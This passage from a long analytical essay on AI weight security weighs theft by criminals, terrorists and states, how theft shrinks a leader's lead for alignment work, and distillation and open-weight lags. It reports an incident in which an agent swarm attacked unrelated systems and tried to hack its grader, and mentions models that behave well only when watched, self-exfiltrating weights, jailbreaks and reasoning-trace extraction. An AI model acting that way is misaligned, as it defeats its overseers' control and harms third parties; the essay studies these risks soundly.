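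But a jailbreak gives an attacker much less than a stolen copy of the weights. Someone who gets past Astra's refusals still has to avoid the classifiers and the later checks on accounts, and OpenAI can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Anthropic could close the gap on its feedback platforms, and it went through the logs to see what the contractors had done with the key. A developer can't fix a stolen copy or see how it has been used. Outsiders also can't jailbreak a model that a company uses only internally, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has one.

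How much theft adds to the risk of misuse therefore depends on how long the harmful project takes. Anthropic thinks that sustained help from a model raises biological risk more than a single exchange does. Zvi agrees that this is likely, but notes that someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer. A jailbreak would serve that person nearly as well as the weights, but the weights are far better for a group that wants to run hundreds of agents against foreign networks for months. Improvements like the one from 59% to 91.5% also widen the difference, because they make a served model harder to misuse and so make a stolen one more valuable.

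### Criminals, terrorists and states

Criminals would mostly want money, so they would use a stolen model for fraud, extortion and break-ins. They are already trying this with the models companies sell. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, hacking, surveillance and weapons development. All but one of the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. According to WDBO's account of the report, Anthropic thinks even individuals working alone can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

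The more serious danger from criminals is that they would pass the weights on. A gang that sells the file can't stop the buyer from making more copies, so the price would fall quickly after the first few sales. The gang therefore has a reason to look for one rich buyer, perhaps a government. If it fails to find one, the file could end up with anyone who has the chips to run it.

A terrorist group would mainly want stolen weights to help it make a weapon that it could not otherwise make. Few such groups could steal frontier weights themselves. RAND puts well-funded terrorists in the same class as criminal syndicates, and most terrorist groups are not well funded. A group is more likely to get the model after somebody else has leaked or sold it, and it would then face the practical laboratory problems that most people in the trial failed to overcome. Several things would therefore have to go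 wrong in succession before terrorists could use a stolen model to create a new plague, but the risk is still worth worrying about because so many people could die.

States are the most capable thieves, and their aims differ from those of other thieves. In Anthropic's *Position on open-weights models*, the main worry is an authoritarian government that uses powerful AI for its armed forces and for surveillance and repression. Misuse by others for cyberattacks or biological weapons comes second. On this view, the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A stolen model would serve them just as well. Anthropic has also found that models are steadily improving at simulated tasks in intelligence and weapons development, and that open-weight models are behind the frontier but often already good enough to cause concern.

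Some states seem to be interested in biological weapons too. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's report on misuse and described some of the cases as state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. McPhillips reports in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got round regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research, and that Anthropic blocked their accounts. Outsiders can't easily judge how close any of this work was to a weapon. But these users wanted a frontier model's help, and Anthropic could cut them off because the model ran on its servers. With a stolen copy, they could have carried on without Anthropic knowing.

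States are the thieves most likely to succeed in stealing weights and the least likely to spread them, because their advantage lasts only while few others have the model, and publishing it would also help their enemies and dissidents. The harm would come mainly through military power, espionage and repression, which is serious but quite different from mass-casualty terrorism. The theft would do less harm if the state could soon get an equally good model from an open-weight developer. The model's lawful owners could also abuse it in some of the same ways.

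States sometimes fail to keep their secrets, however. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers had used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. A stolen model held by an intelligence agency could leak in the same way, and it would keep working after the leak became known, whereas a software flaw can be patched.

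## If alignment is hard: theft, a shrinking lead and careless deployment

A stolen model can do great harm even if the thief means well. If alignment is hard, the worst mistake is to build or run a very capable system before anyone knows how to make it safe, and a government with ordinary aims could make that mistake as easily as a criminal. A developer needs time to avoid it, and has time to spare only while its rivals are some way behind. In this scenario, the case for weight security therefore depends on how theft affects the leader's head start and what the thief does with the model.

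### How a developer spends a lead

A project's lead is the time the follower would need to match what the leader can do now. The leader uses this time by pausing or slowing work on more capable models and moving staff and computers to safety research, while the follower catches up. A leader that is nine months ahead and pauses for four months is five months ahead afterwards. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) calls this burning the lead. Alexander thinks that if nobody can get a global pause, careful developers should burn their lead as late as possible, just before superintelligence, because their researchers could then work with very advanced AI systems. Alexander also calls this plan dangerous. The developer would have to recognise when it was just short of superintelligence, and it would have to save part of its lead for whatever it built after the pause.

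The time available for safety work depends on who is willing to act. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by political will. In plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled advance. In plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. In plan D, the company has little interest in slowing down, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. In plan E, there is almost no effort.

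Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. Time cannot explain all of that difference, since a world capable of plan A would probably also be more careful in other ways. But Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into plans C and D, where any lead would last only months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen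 the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own models and has also delayed a training run, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

These waits add less time than their length suggests. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Even those totals probably overstate the delay, because staff can continue their research with the previous model during each wait.

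Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the real delay. Lifland generously assumed that the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In the model, this wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait delayed the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Putting off one training run by six weeks, while other research continued, delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates this. All these figures are medians with a wide spread.

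Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even if AI systems speed up the safety research, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, using up its lead would not give any company enough time, and guarding the weights will not change that. The lead matters most if a few extra months of work would substantially lower the risk. Amodei's hope for what a year or two could do makes that more plausible, but nobody knows whether a few months would help that much.

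### What theft does to the lead

Suppose the follower is nine months behind, and the leader wants to pause for four months. The follower steals the leader's best model, which is a month old, and needs two months to get it running. If it then advances at the leader's pace, it needs one more month to cover the progress the leader has made since training that model. The theft has cut the lead from nine months to three, so the follower would catch up with the paused leader a month before the pause ended.

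In this calculation, the follower ends up three months behind whether it started nine months or three years behind, so theft erases more time when the lead is longer. A government that had secured a three-year lead under plan B could lose almost all of it in one theft.

A follower with fewer chips than the leader can run fewer experiments and train smaller models, so it takes longer to cover the last month's progress. The lead after the theft is *d* + *a*/*s* months, where *d* is the time needed to get the stolen model running, *a* is the model's age, and *s* is the follower's pace as a fraction of the leader's. If this is more than the original lead, the follower has gained nothing from the theft. In the example, *d* is two and *a* is one.

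| Follower's pace after the theft | New lead | What happens to a four-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 3 months | The follower draws level a month before it ends |
| Half | 4 months | The follower draws level just as it ends |
| A quarter | 6 months | It fits, with two months to spare |
| A seventh | 9 months | It fits as it did before the theft |

A follower short of chips may also need more than two months to deploy the model at a useful scale. But the stolen model could speed up the follower's own research. Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If using the stolen model for research raised the follower's pace from a quarter of the leader's to half, the lead would be four months instead of six.

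The worst time for a theft is the start of a pause. The leader's best model does not go out of date during the pause, so *a* is zero and the follower catches up after two months, however slow its own research is. A leader following Alexander's advice would also be pausing with the most capable model it had ever built, and would have to guard the weights for months against thieves who knew or could guess that nothing better was coming soon.

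Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness. Suppose a thief copies a new model on the day training ends and needs two months to get it running. Under a 90-day wait, the thief could start using the model for AI research a month before the company that built it, whereas under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company would start about six weeks before the thief. A law with a long wait therefore also needs strong security requirements. Amodei's outline would make companies assess their security risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, but an assessment alone would not prevent theft.

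This argument assumes that the leader is far enough ahead for theft to shrink its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on alignment when the time comes. Häggström describes OpenAI as Anthropic's main competitor, and if OpenAI were three weeks behind, Anthropic could pause for at most three weeks without losing its lead. A foreign government that stole Anthropic's model and ended up three months behind would not shorten that pause.

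The leading companies could have more time for safety work if they slowed down together. In Alexander's version of the plan, the careful companies pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless company lasts. If Anthropic and OpenAI did this, and the nearest company outside the agreement were nine months behind, they could pause for up to nine months. A theft from either company could cut that to three, so their joint lead would be only as safe as the weaker company's security. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate in roughly this way, but notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Without such an agreement, weight security may protect very little time for safety work.

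### The hurried leader and the unprepared thief

A shorter lead can do harm in two ways: the thief may deploy a system carelessly, or the leader may release its own too early. Which one happens depends partly on whether the leader finds out about the theft. If it does, it may cut its safety work short for fear of being overtaken, even if the thief is careful or never deploys anything.

If the leader does not discover the theft, it may continue its planned pause while the follower overtakes it. The leader will then have spent the pause on safety research for a system that the follower is building, and the follower may never use the results. This is a real possibility because the most sophisticated thefts by states usually stay secret.

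Suspicion of theft alone can also shorten a pause. Suppose the leader in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival already has its weights. If it pauses for four months, there is a 30% risk that the follower catches up before the pause ends. If it pauses for just under three months, there is almost no risk. A cautious leader may choose the shorter pause and so lose more than a month of safety work because of poor security, even if nobody stole anything.

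Some evidence suggests that developers reason this way. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also argues that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Anyone who accepts precautions for that reason will accept fewer once the advantage is gone. Theft does less of this damage if the leader was never going to slow down.

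The thief's own use of the model is a separate danger. A developer unsure whether its model is aligned can still get useful work out of it by monitoring it, restricting its access and testing whether it could get around those restrictions. But the thief has to build its own safeguards for a model whose faults it has not had time to learn.

According to Amodei, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. A thief might have no equivalent of the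 OpenAI staff who work on preventing such incidents.

Training the stolen model further is probably more dangerous than running it as it is. The leader has already used the same model, though under closer guard, and presumably without a catastrophe, so there is some reason to think the copy will not cause one straight away. Nobody has any experience with the model that the thief trains next. If it is more capable than anything the leader has built, the thief will be the first to face the hardest part of the alignment problem, with less preparation than the leader had.

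### Are thieves likely to be careless?

Ladish described a selection effect in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, by which thieves tend to be careless. This is plausible for criminals but less obvious for states.

Ladish's own examples of espionage suggest that Chinese intelligence steals whatever is valuable enough. China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter and built a similar aircraft. It also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including many fingerprints. But these thefts are weak evidence of how carefully Chinese engineers test an aircraft, and the spies who steal a model may have nothing to do with the laboratory that runs it.

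The size of the selection effect depends on how much more willing careless groups are to steal. Suppose half the groups able to steal a model would handle it carefully and half would not. If the careless ones are twice as likely to try, and all attempts are equally likely to succeed, two thirds of thieves will be careless. If almost every government able to steal the model would try, the share will be about half, and a theft will be almost no evidence of whether the thief is careful.

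A government also has selfish reasons to be careful. Rulers who value control highly will not want an AI system that disobeys them, and they may be quicker than a company to shut down one that frightens them. So Ladish's argument is weak if it is about the motives of states.

A better argument is that even a sensible government could take risks with a stolen model that it would have refused to take as the leader. A follower has no lead to give up, so any time it spends on safety leaves it further behind. A stolen model also loses its value quickly while the leader is still advancing, which gives the thief a reason to deploy it at once. Even if the leader published its safety methods, a follower in a hurry would adopt them only if they took little time and effort, which is unlikely if alignment is hard.

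The thief may also be careless out of ignorance. During training, the leader may have learned that its model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, or that a particular test makes the model look safer than it is. The thief could also steal the documents that record this, but it would need to know which ones mattered and to trust them. Ladish's conclusion is therefore probably right even for states, though mostly because a thief would be in a hurry and know less about the model than its developer does.

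### The theft in AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 describes such a theft in detail. It is fiction written as a forecast, so it cannot show that a theft would turn out this way. But it gives dates and numbers for the steps, and some of these can now be checked.

In the scenario, China is about six months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain, until early 2027, when it steals the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model, Agent-2. For the rest of the year it is only two or three months behind, and the theft makes the race more intense on both sides. In Dean's security supplement, the US government discovers the theft within a month and helps OpenBrain protect its models. Going from the third security level to the fifth takes about a year, even with superhuman AI systems doing some of the work. China, now close enough to fear sabotage, splits its researchers into isolated groups and watches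 them closely.

Dean's assumptions for 2026 have held up unevenly:

- **Security.** Dean expected the leading American companies to have good reason to reach the third level during 2026. They are probably at the second or third now, so the forecast was about right or slightly optimistic. Dean also expected little change in office security, and the recorder hidden at OpenAI does nothing to contradict that.
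- **AI research.** Dean thought models would reach sensitive levels of usefulness for AI research in 2026. Amodei's account of the summer fits this well.
- **The gap with China.** This is difficult to check, because companies do not release all their best models. Lifland's remark that the American lead is far short of many years is consistent with six months, but also with twice that.
- **A single Chinese project.** Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national effort around the middle of 2026. There is no public sign of this, and companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai remain separate.

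The last miss matters for the theft because, in the scenario, the stolen weights go to a project with the whole country's chips and best researchers. If the thief gave them to one company among several, that company would have less computing power than such a project, which in the earlier example would leave the leader with a longer lead. If the state gave them to every company, more groups would be running the model and could make a mistake.

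Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, which describes a slower default path. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's best model is already making AI research a thousand times faster by December 2027. Three more years would give companies longer to improve their security, but would also give thieves longer to get in. *AI 2027* dates the theft to early 2027, which has not arrived yet.

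### What a few months of delay are worth

Complete protection may not be necessary. Karnofsky valued even a delay of some months. He thought there might be only a few months between AI systems at roughly human level and far more capable ones, but during those months a careful developer could have large numbers of AI systems working on alignment.

The earlier example supports this. Suppose the leader starts a four-month pause, a thief begins copying its best model the same day, and the thief needs two months to get the copy running. If the copying takes no time, the thief has the model running halfway through the pause. If the defences stretch the copying to three months, the theft still succeeds, but the thief doesn't have the model running until a month after the pause ends.

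A theft may also be too slow to be worth attempting. In AI 2027, after Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so that copying its next model would take more than three months. China is only two or three months behind, so it could expect to match that model by itself before the copying finished. Such barriers also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

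This offers only limited comfort. An intruder who has been inside the network for a year can start or even finish copying the weights before the pause begins. Models are also getting better for their size, and smaller files take less time to copy out of a data centre. The extra months help only if the leader can do something useful with them. Karnofsky's hope depends on AI systems being able to do much of the alignment research. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this nebulous and doubts that they would produce a solution within a year or two.

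### When the follower depends on leaks

The argument so far has assumed that the follower can advance without the leader's help. If the follower advances mainly by copying, the leader can slow down without losing much of its lead, because the follower will soon run out of things to copy and slow down too. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. He now favours regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to match the rules.

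A follower that can only copy the leader's models will never overtake it, so the leader could have plenty of time for safety work even if its weights are badly protected. This is the most serious complication for the argument that theft shrinks the leader's lead and so leaves it no time for safety. The leader would also gain little by racing ahead, since the follower would soon have whatever it built.

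To see when this matters, suppose (with invented figures) that an AI system becomes dangerous after six more months of progress at the leader's usual pace, and that the leader stops now. The follower has the abilities the leader had nine months ago. If security is bad, the follower steals the leader's model, gets it running in two months, and makes the last six months of progress itself. If security is good, it has to make all fifteen months of progress itself.

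If the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's used to be, it reaches the dangerous level after 8 months with bad security and 15 months with good security. If its research is only a sixth as fast, it takes 38 months with bad security and 90 with good. Whether the extra time from good security matters depends on how long alignment takes.

| Time alignment needs | Fast follower (8 or 15 months) | Slow follower (38 or 90 months) |
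|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Good security makes the difference | Enough time either way |
| 2 years | Too little time either way | Enough time either way |
| 5 years | Too little time either way | Good security makes the difference |

Good security always gains the leader time here, with 52 months gained against the slow follower and 7 against the faster one. But the leader may not need the extra time. The complication outweighs the main argument when the follower's own research is so slow that the leader could finish its alignment work even after a theft. Against the slow follower, the leader could do this if the work takes no more than about three years.

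The leader would also need to stop before it builds a dangerous model. After that, a thief needs only the weights and the two months it takes to get them running, however weak its own research is. Alexander's plan, which has the leader pause at the last moment, is much more exposed to theft than a slowdown that starts now. Other companies in the leader's country would have to slow down as well, or the thief could steal from them. A government with fewer new models to steal might also spend more on its own research and follow more quickly than expected.

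A leader might combine the two approaches by advancing no faster than the follower could manage alone and saving its real pause for the end. Weak security would do it relatively little harm while its models are too weak to be dangerous. By the final pause, it would need to be able to keep state attackers out for months.

Kokotajlo's view, if right, also gives no reason to leave weights unprotected. No state is confirmed to have stolen frontier weights, so whatever China is copying probably comes mostly by other routes, such as published research, hired staff and the outputs of American models. China could still use those routes if companies secured their weights, so a slowdown in America would still slow China.

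## What a thief still lacks, and other routes to the same capability

Guarding weights makes sense only if they give a thief something that is hard to get in other ways. Stolen weights are useless without chips, and the thief still lacks the people who know how to run and improve the model. A rival might also get much the same capability without the weights, by learning the developer's methods, training on the model's answers, or waiting for another company to publish a model that is nearly as good.

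### Chips, software and the next model

In the security forecast for AI 2027, Dean assumed that a frontier model's weights fill about 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need 15 of them to hold the file, plus some more for the text the model was processing. That is about two ordinary eight-chip servers, which a successful criminal gang could afford to rent.

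Running many copies is much harder. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. This estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and China may get more chips. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, lists smuggling, remote access to foreign hardware and domestic production as ways for China to close the gap. But 7% is a reasonable figure for estimating how a chip shortage would affect a thief.

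Suppose a thief wants 100 AI agents to attack foreign networks around the clock for 90 days, each producing 50 tokens a second. They would produce about 39 billion tokens, which would cost just under $200,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's upper figure from 2024. A government that wanted to automate AI research might want a million agents for the same 90 days, which would cost nearly $2 billion. It would also need more chips to run the experiments those agents designed.

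A thief with 7% of the leader's chips could run the hacking campaign at full size but only 7% of the research programme. Research might slow down less than that, because each extra chip probably adds less than the one before. If the speed of research rose with the square root of the number of chips, the thief would work at about 26% of the leader's pace. In the earlier example of a nine-month lead, a theft would cut the lead to about six months at that pace, but wouldn't cut it at all if the thief worked at 7% of the leader's pace.

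Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more pessimistic in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried most that China would steal a model able to do AI research just before such models started improving themselves rapidly. He thought China could then automate its own research at once, even from far behind, and that any American lead would vanish. That seems too strong if China has a small fraction of the chips, though he also thought China might eventually build more computing capacity than the United States.

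A shortage of chips gives much more protection if alignment is hard than if it is easy. The shortage slows a rival who wants to overtake the leader, but hardly hinders someone who wants to carry out one attack.

The other things a thief lacks are easier to replace. A model needs software to spread its work across chips, and other software, often called scaffolding, to use tools and keep track of long tasks. Public versions of both exist. A competent team would need weeks or months to adapt them to an unfamiliar model, and might run it less efficiently than its developer does.

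The thief also doesn't get the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but a rival building a successor still needs the rest. They cite estimates that better methods have made computing about three times as productive each year, while the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together, these trends multiply effective computing about fifteenfold a year. If they continued, a stolen model would represent only about half the frontier's effective computing after three months.

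### Stealing the methods instead

A rival who wants to keep building new models may get more from the developer's methods than from its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, and include better model designs, better training methods and cheaper ways of running models. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but has to train or improve a model to benefit from an insight, which may then improve every later model too. For example, a company that stole the technique of training on people's ratings before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made each of its own models more useful.

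For the July 2026 study, researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from RAND's work on weights and added six: drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, surveillance from outside it, former employees, and poisoned training data, which could cause a company's own AI system to leak information it holds.

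The study defines five security levels for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker that RAND used for weights. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice, such as giving people only the information they need. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme for detecting insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth would change how researchers live and work, and could involve isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Each level includes the protections for weights at the same level, but a company can choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

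Such drastic measures are necessary because companies can't lock insights in one place. The same training method may exist in code, a design document, office messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The experts rated several kinds of theft as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees. Valuable ideas also aren't reliably larger or more complicated than trivial ones. The attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models depend on, is simple enough for an expert to explain over the phone.

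Dean compares 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of secret insights, a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes that a company produces in a month. He writes that stealing the insights takes around a million times less bandwidth, but his figures give a ratio of about two billion. A connection that would take a month to carry the weights would carry the insights in just over a thousandth of a second. Limiting the bandwidth out of a data centre can therefore delay the theft of weights for months, but it does not protect insights.

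An employee could also memorise a kilobyte, about 170 words of English. Dean expected around 2,000 people at the leading American companies to have access to more than a tenth of the most important secrets through 2026. Rivals can hire such people legally. But a thief has to know which 170 words matter, and may need much more context to use them.

Aschenbrenner argued that companies' methods need the strongest protection years before their weights do. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would not help China much, whereas companies were already inventing the methods for much more powerful systems. He estimated that better methods made computing about 3.2 times as productive each year, which compounds to tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. He therefore considered the methods worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing. By comparison,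 he thought American controls on chip exports perhaps tripled costs for Chinese companies.

Even on these figures, stealing insights wouldn't make up for a shortage of chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and methods a tenth as productive has a hundredth of the leader's effective computing. Stealing the methods would raise that tenfold, to a tenth, but the leader would still have ten times as many chips.

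Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier, but it is hard to tell how much theft contributed. He listed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, among the breakthroughs that secrecy might keep from China. In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely in that way, and published an account of its method. DeepSeek may have got the idea from a leak, from studying American models or from its own research. In the last two cases, better security would not have helped much.

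Aschenbrenner was therefore probably right that insights matter sooner than weights, but too confident that secrecy could preserve a lead of years. He thought it could because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and because trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. A company that wants time for safety work should at least restrict access to its insights as trading firms do, since guarding weights alone leaves its lead vulnerable. For misuse, weights matter sooner, because a criminal gang can use finished weights straight away but can't do much with a training method.

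### Training on a model's answers

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing anything, by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. Companies legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones, and CNAS notes that they can target particular skills by choosing the questions.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. The agencies claimed in September that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around regional restrictions and spread their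 requests across many services to avoid detection. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

The advisory does not establish that last claim, and parts of it look careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after R1. The quantities also suggest a more limited role. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. Those answers could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and work as an agent from a much smaller amount of carefully chosen data.

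Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much capability distillation transfers. The agencies say Moonshot trained it using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. But when Moonshot published K3's weights, the model was 95 days behind the best commercial models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). That put it level with a model from about April. Moonshot had only about five weeks between the releases of Fable 5 and K3, so K3 doesn't show what the company could have done with more time. It does suggest that having a large supply of a model's answers does not quickly give a developer the same capability as having the model itself.

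The difference was greater in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, so their models produce few hacking answers for others to copy. Someone with the weights could generate as many as they liked.

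Distillation works better with a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers. The trace shows how the model reached its answer, including approaches it tried and abandoned. Companies usually hide the traces and give customers a summary. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those given summaries.

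These hidden traces have leaked. In August, researchers showed that an encrypted trace from a frontier model could be passed to a weaker model made by the same company. The problem affected Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI blocked this method, but the security company Xint found another way to move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI fixed this second flaw on 23 October, and Xint published its research three days later. Xint did not report training a model on what it recovered, so its work does not show how much a rival could have gained from the traces.

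Somebody was already trying to collect traces on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began by early July and got models to reproduce their protected reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, though *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

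Developers can make distillation harder. O'Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Altering the reasoning text seems less effective. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), rewriting the traces lowered a student model's score on a mathematics competition by about 13%, from 54.17 to 46.88. Developers also cannot hide the model's answers, because customers pay for them.

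How much of a model's ability distillation can copy depends partly on how many outputs the rival collects and how much computing power it has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in April that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On the evidence so far, distillation can bring a competent company within a few months of the frontier on common tasks, but leaves it further behind on tasks that the developer restricts.

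Stealing the weights also makes distillation much more effective. The thief can read every reasoning trace, ask unlimited questions and see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which contains more information than the output text alone. A thief short of chips could use this data to train a smaller model that needs fewer chips to run.

### How far behind published models are

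A rival who does none of these things can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Estimates of the wait depend on how people measure it. Raschka counts back from the day a developer publishes a model's weights to the day a commercial model first reached the same score on a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and also cites Epoch AI's general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, combines 16 tests from five areas and keeps some of the tests private.

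| Source and measure | Date | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, average gap | September 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, five areas, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they cover models from different countries and were made at different times. By Raschka's estimate, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind in December, twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. CAISI tested a model from April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after Barry's estimate. The lag also grows every day until the next open-weight release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind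 a month later.

The choice of tests matters more. On DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks, V4 Pro looked about two months behind instead of eight. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Public tests can overstate a model's ability if its developer has trained for them, even indirectly, or has chosen which results to report. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so its estimate deserves more weight for the period it covers.

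CAISI's scale also shows how much such a lag matters. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A hacker whose plan has several difficult steps could therefore succeed regularly with GPT-5.5 but almost never with V4 Pro.

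Observers still disagree about whether Chinese and open-weight models are catching up with the leading American ones. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American lead, while the former White House adviser David Sacks put that lead at six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that any single set of benchmarks is misleading because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models. They also think that, unlike R1, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

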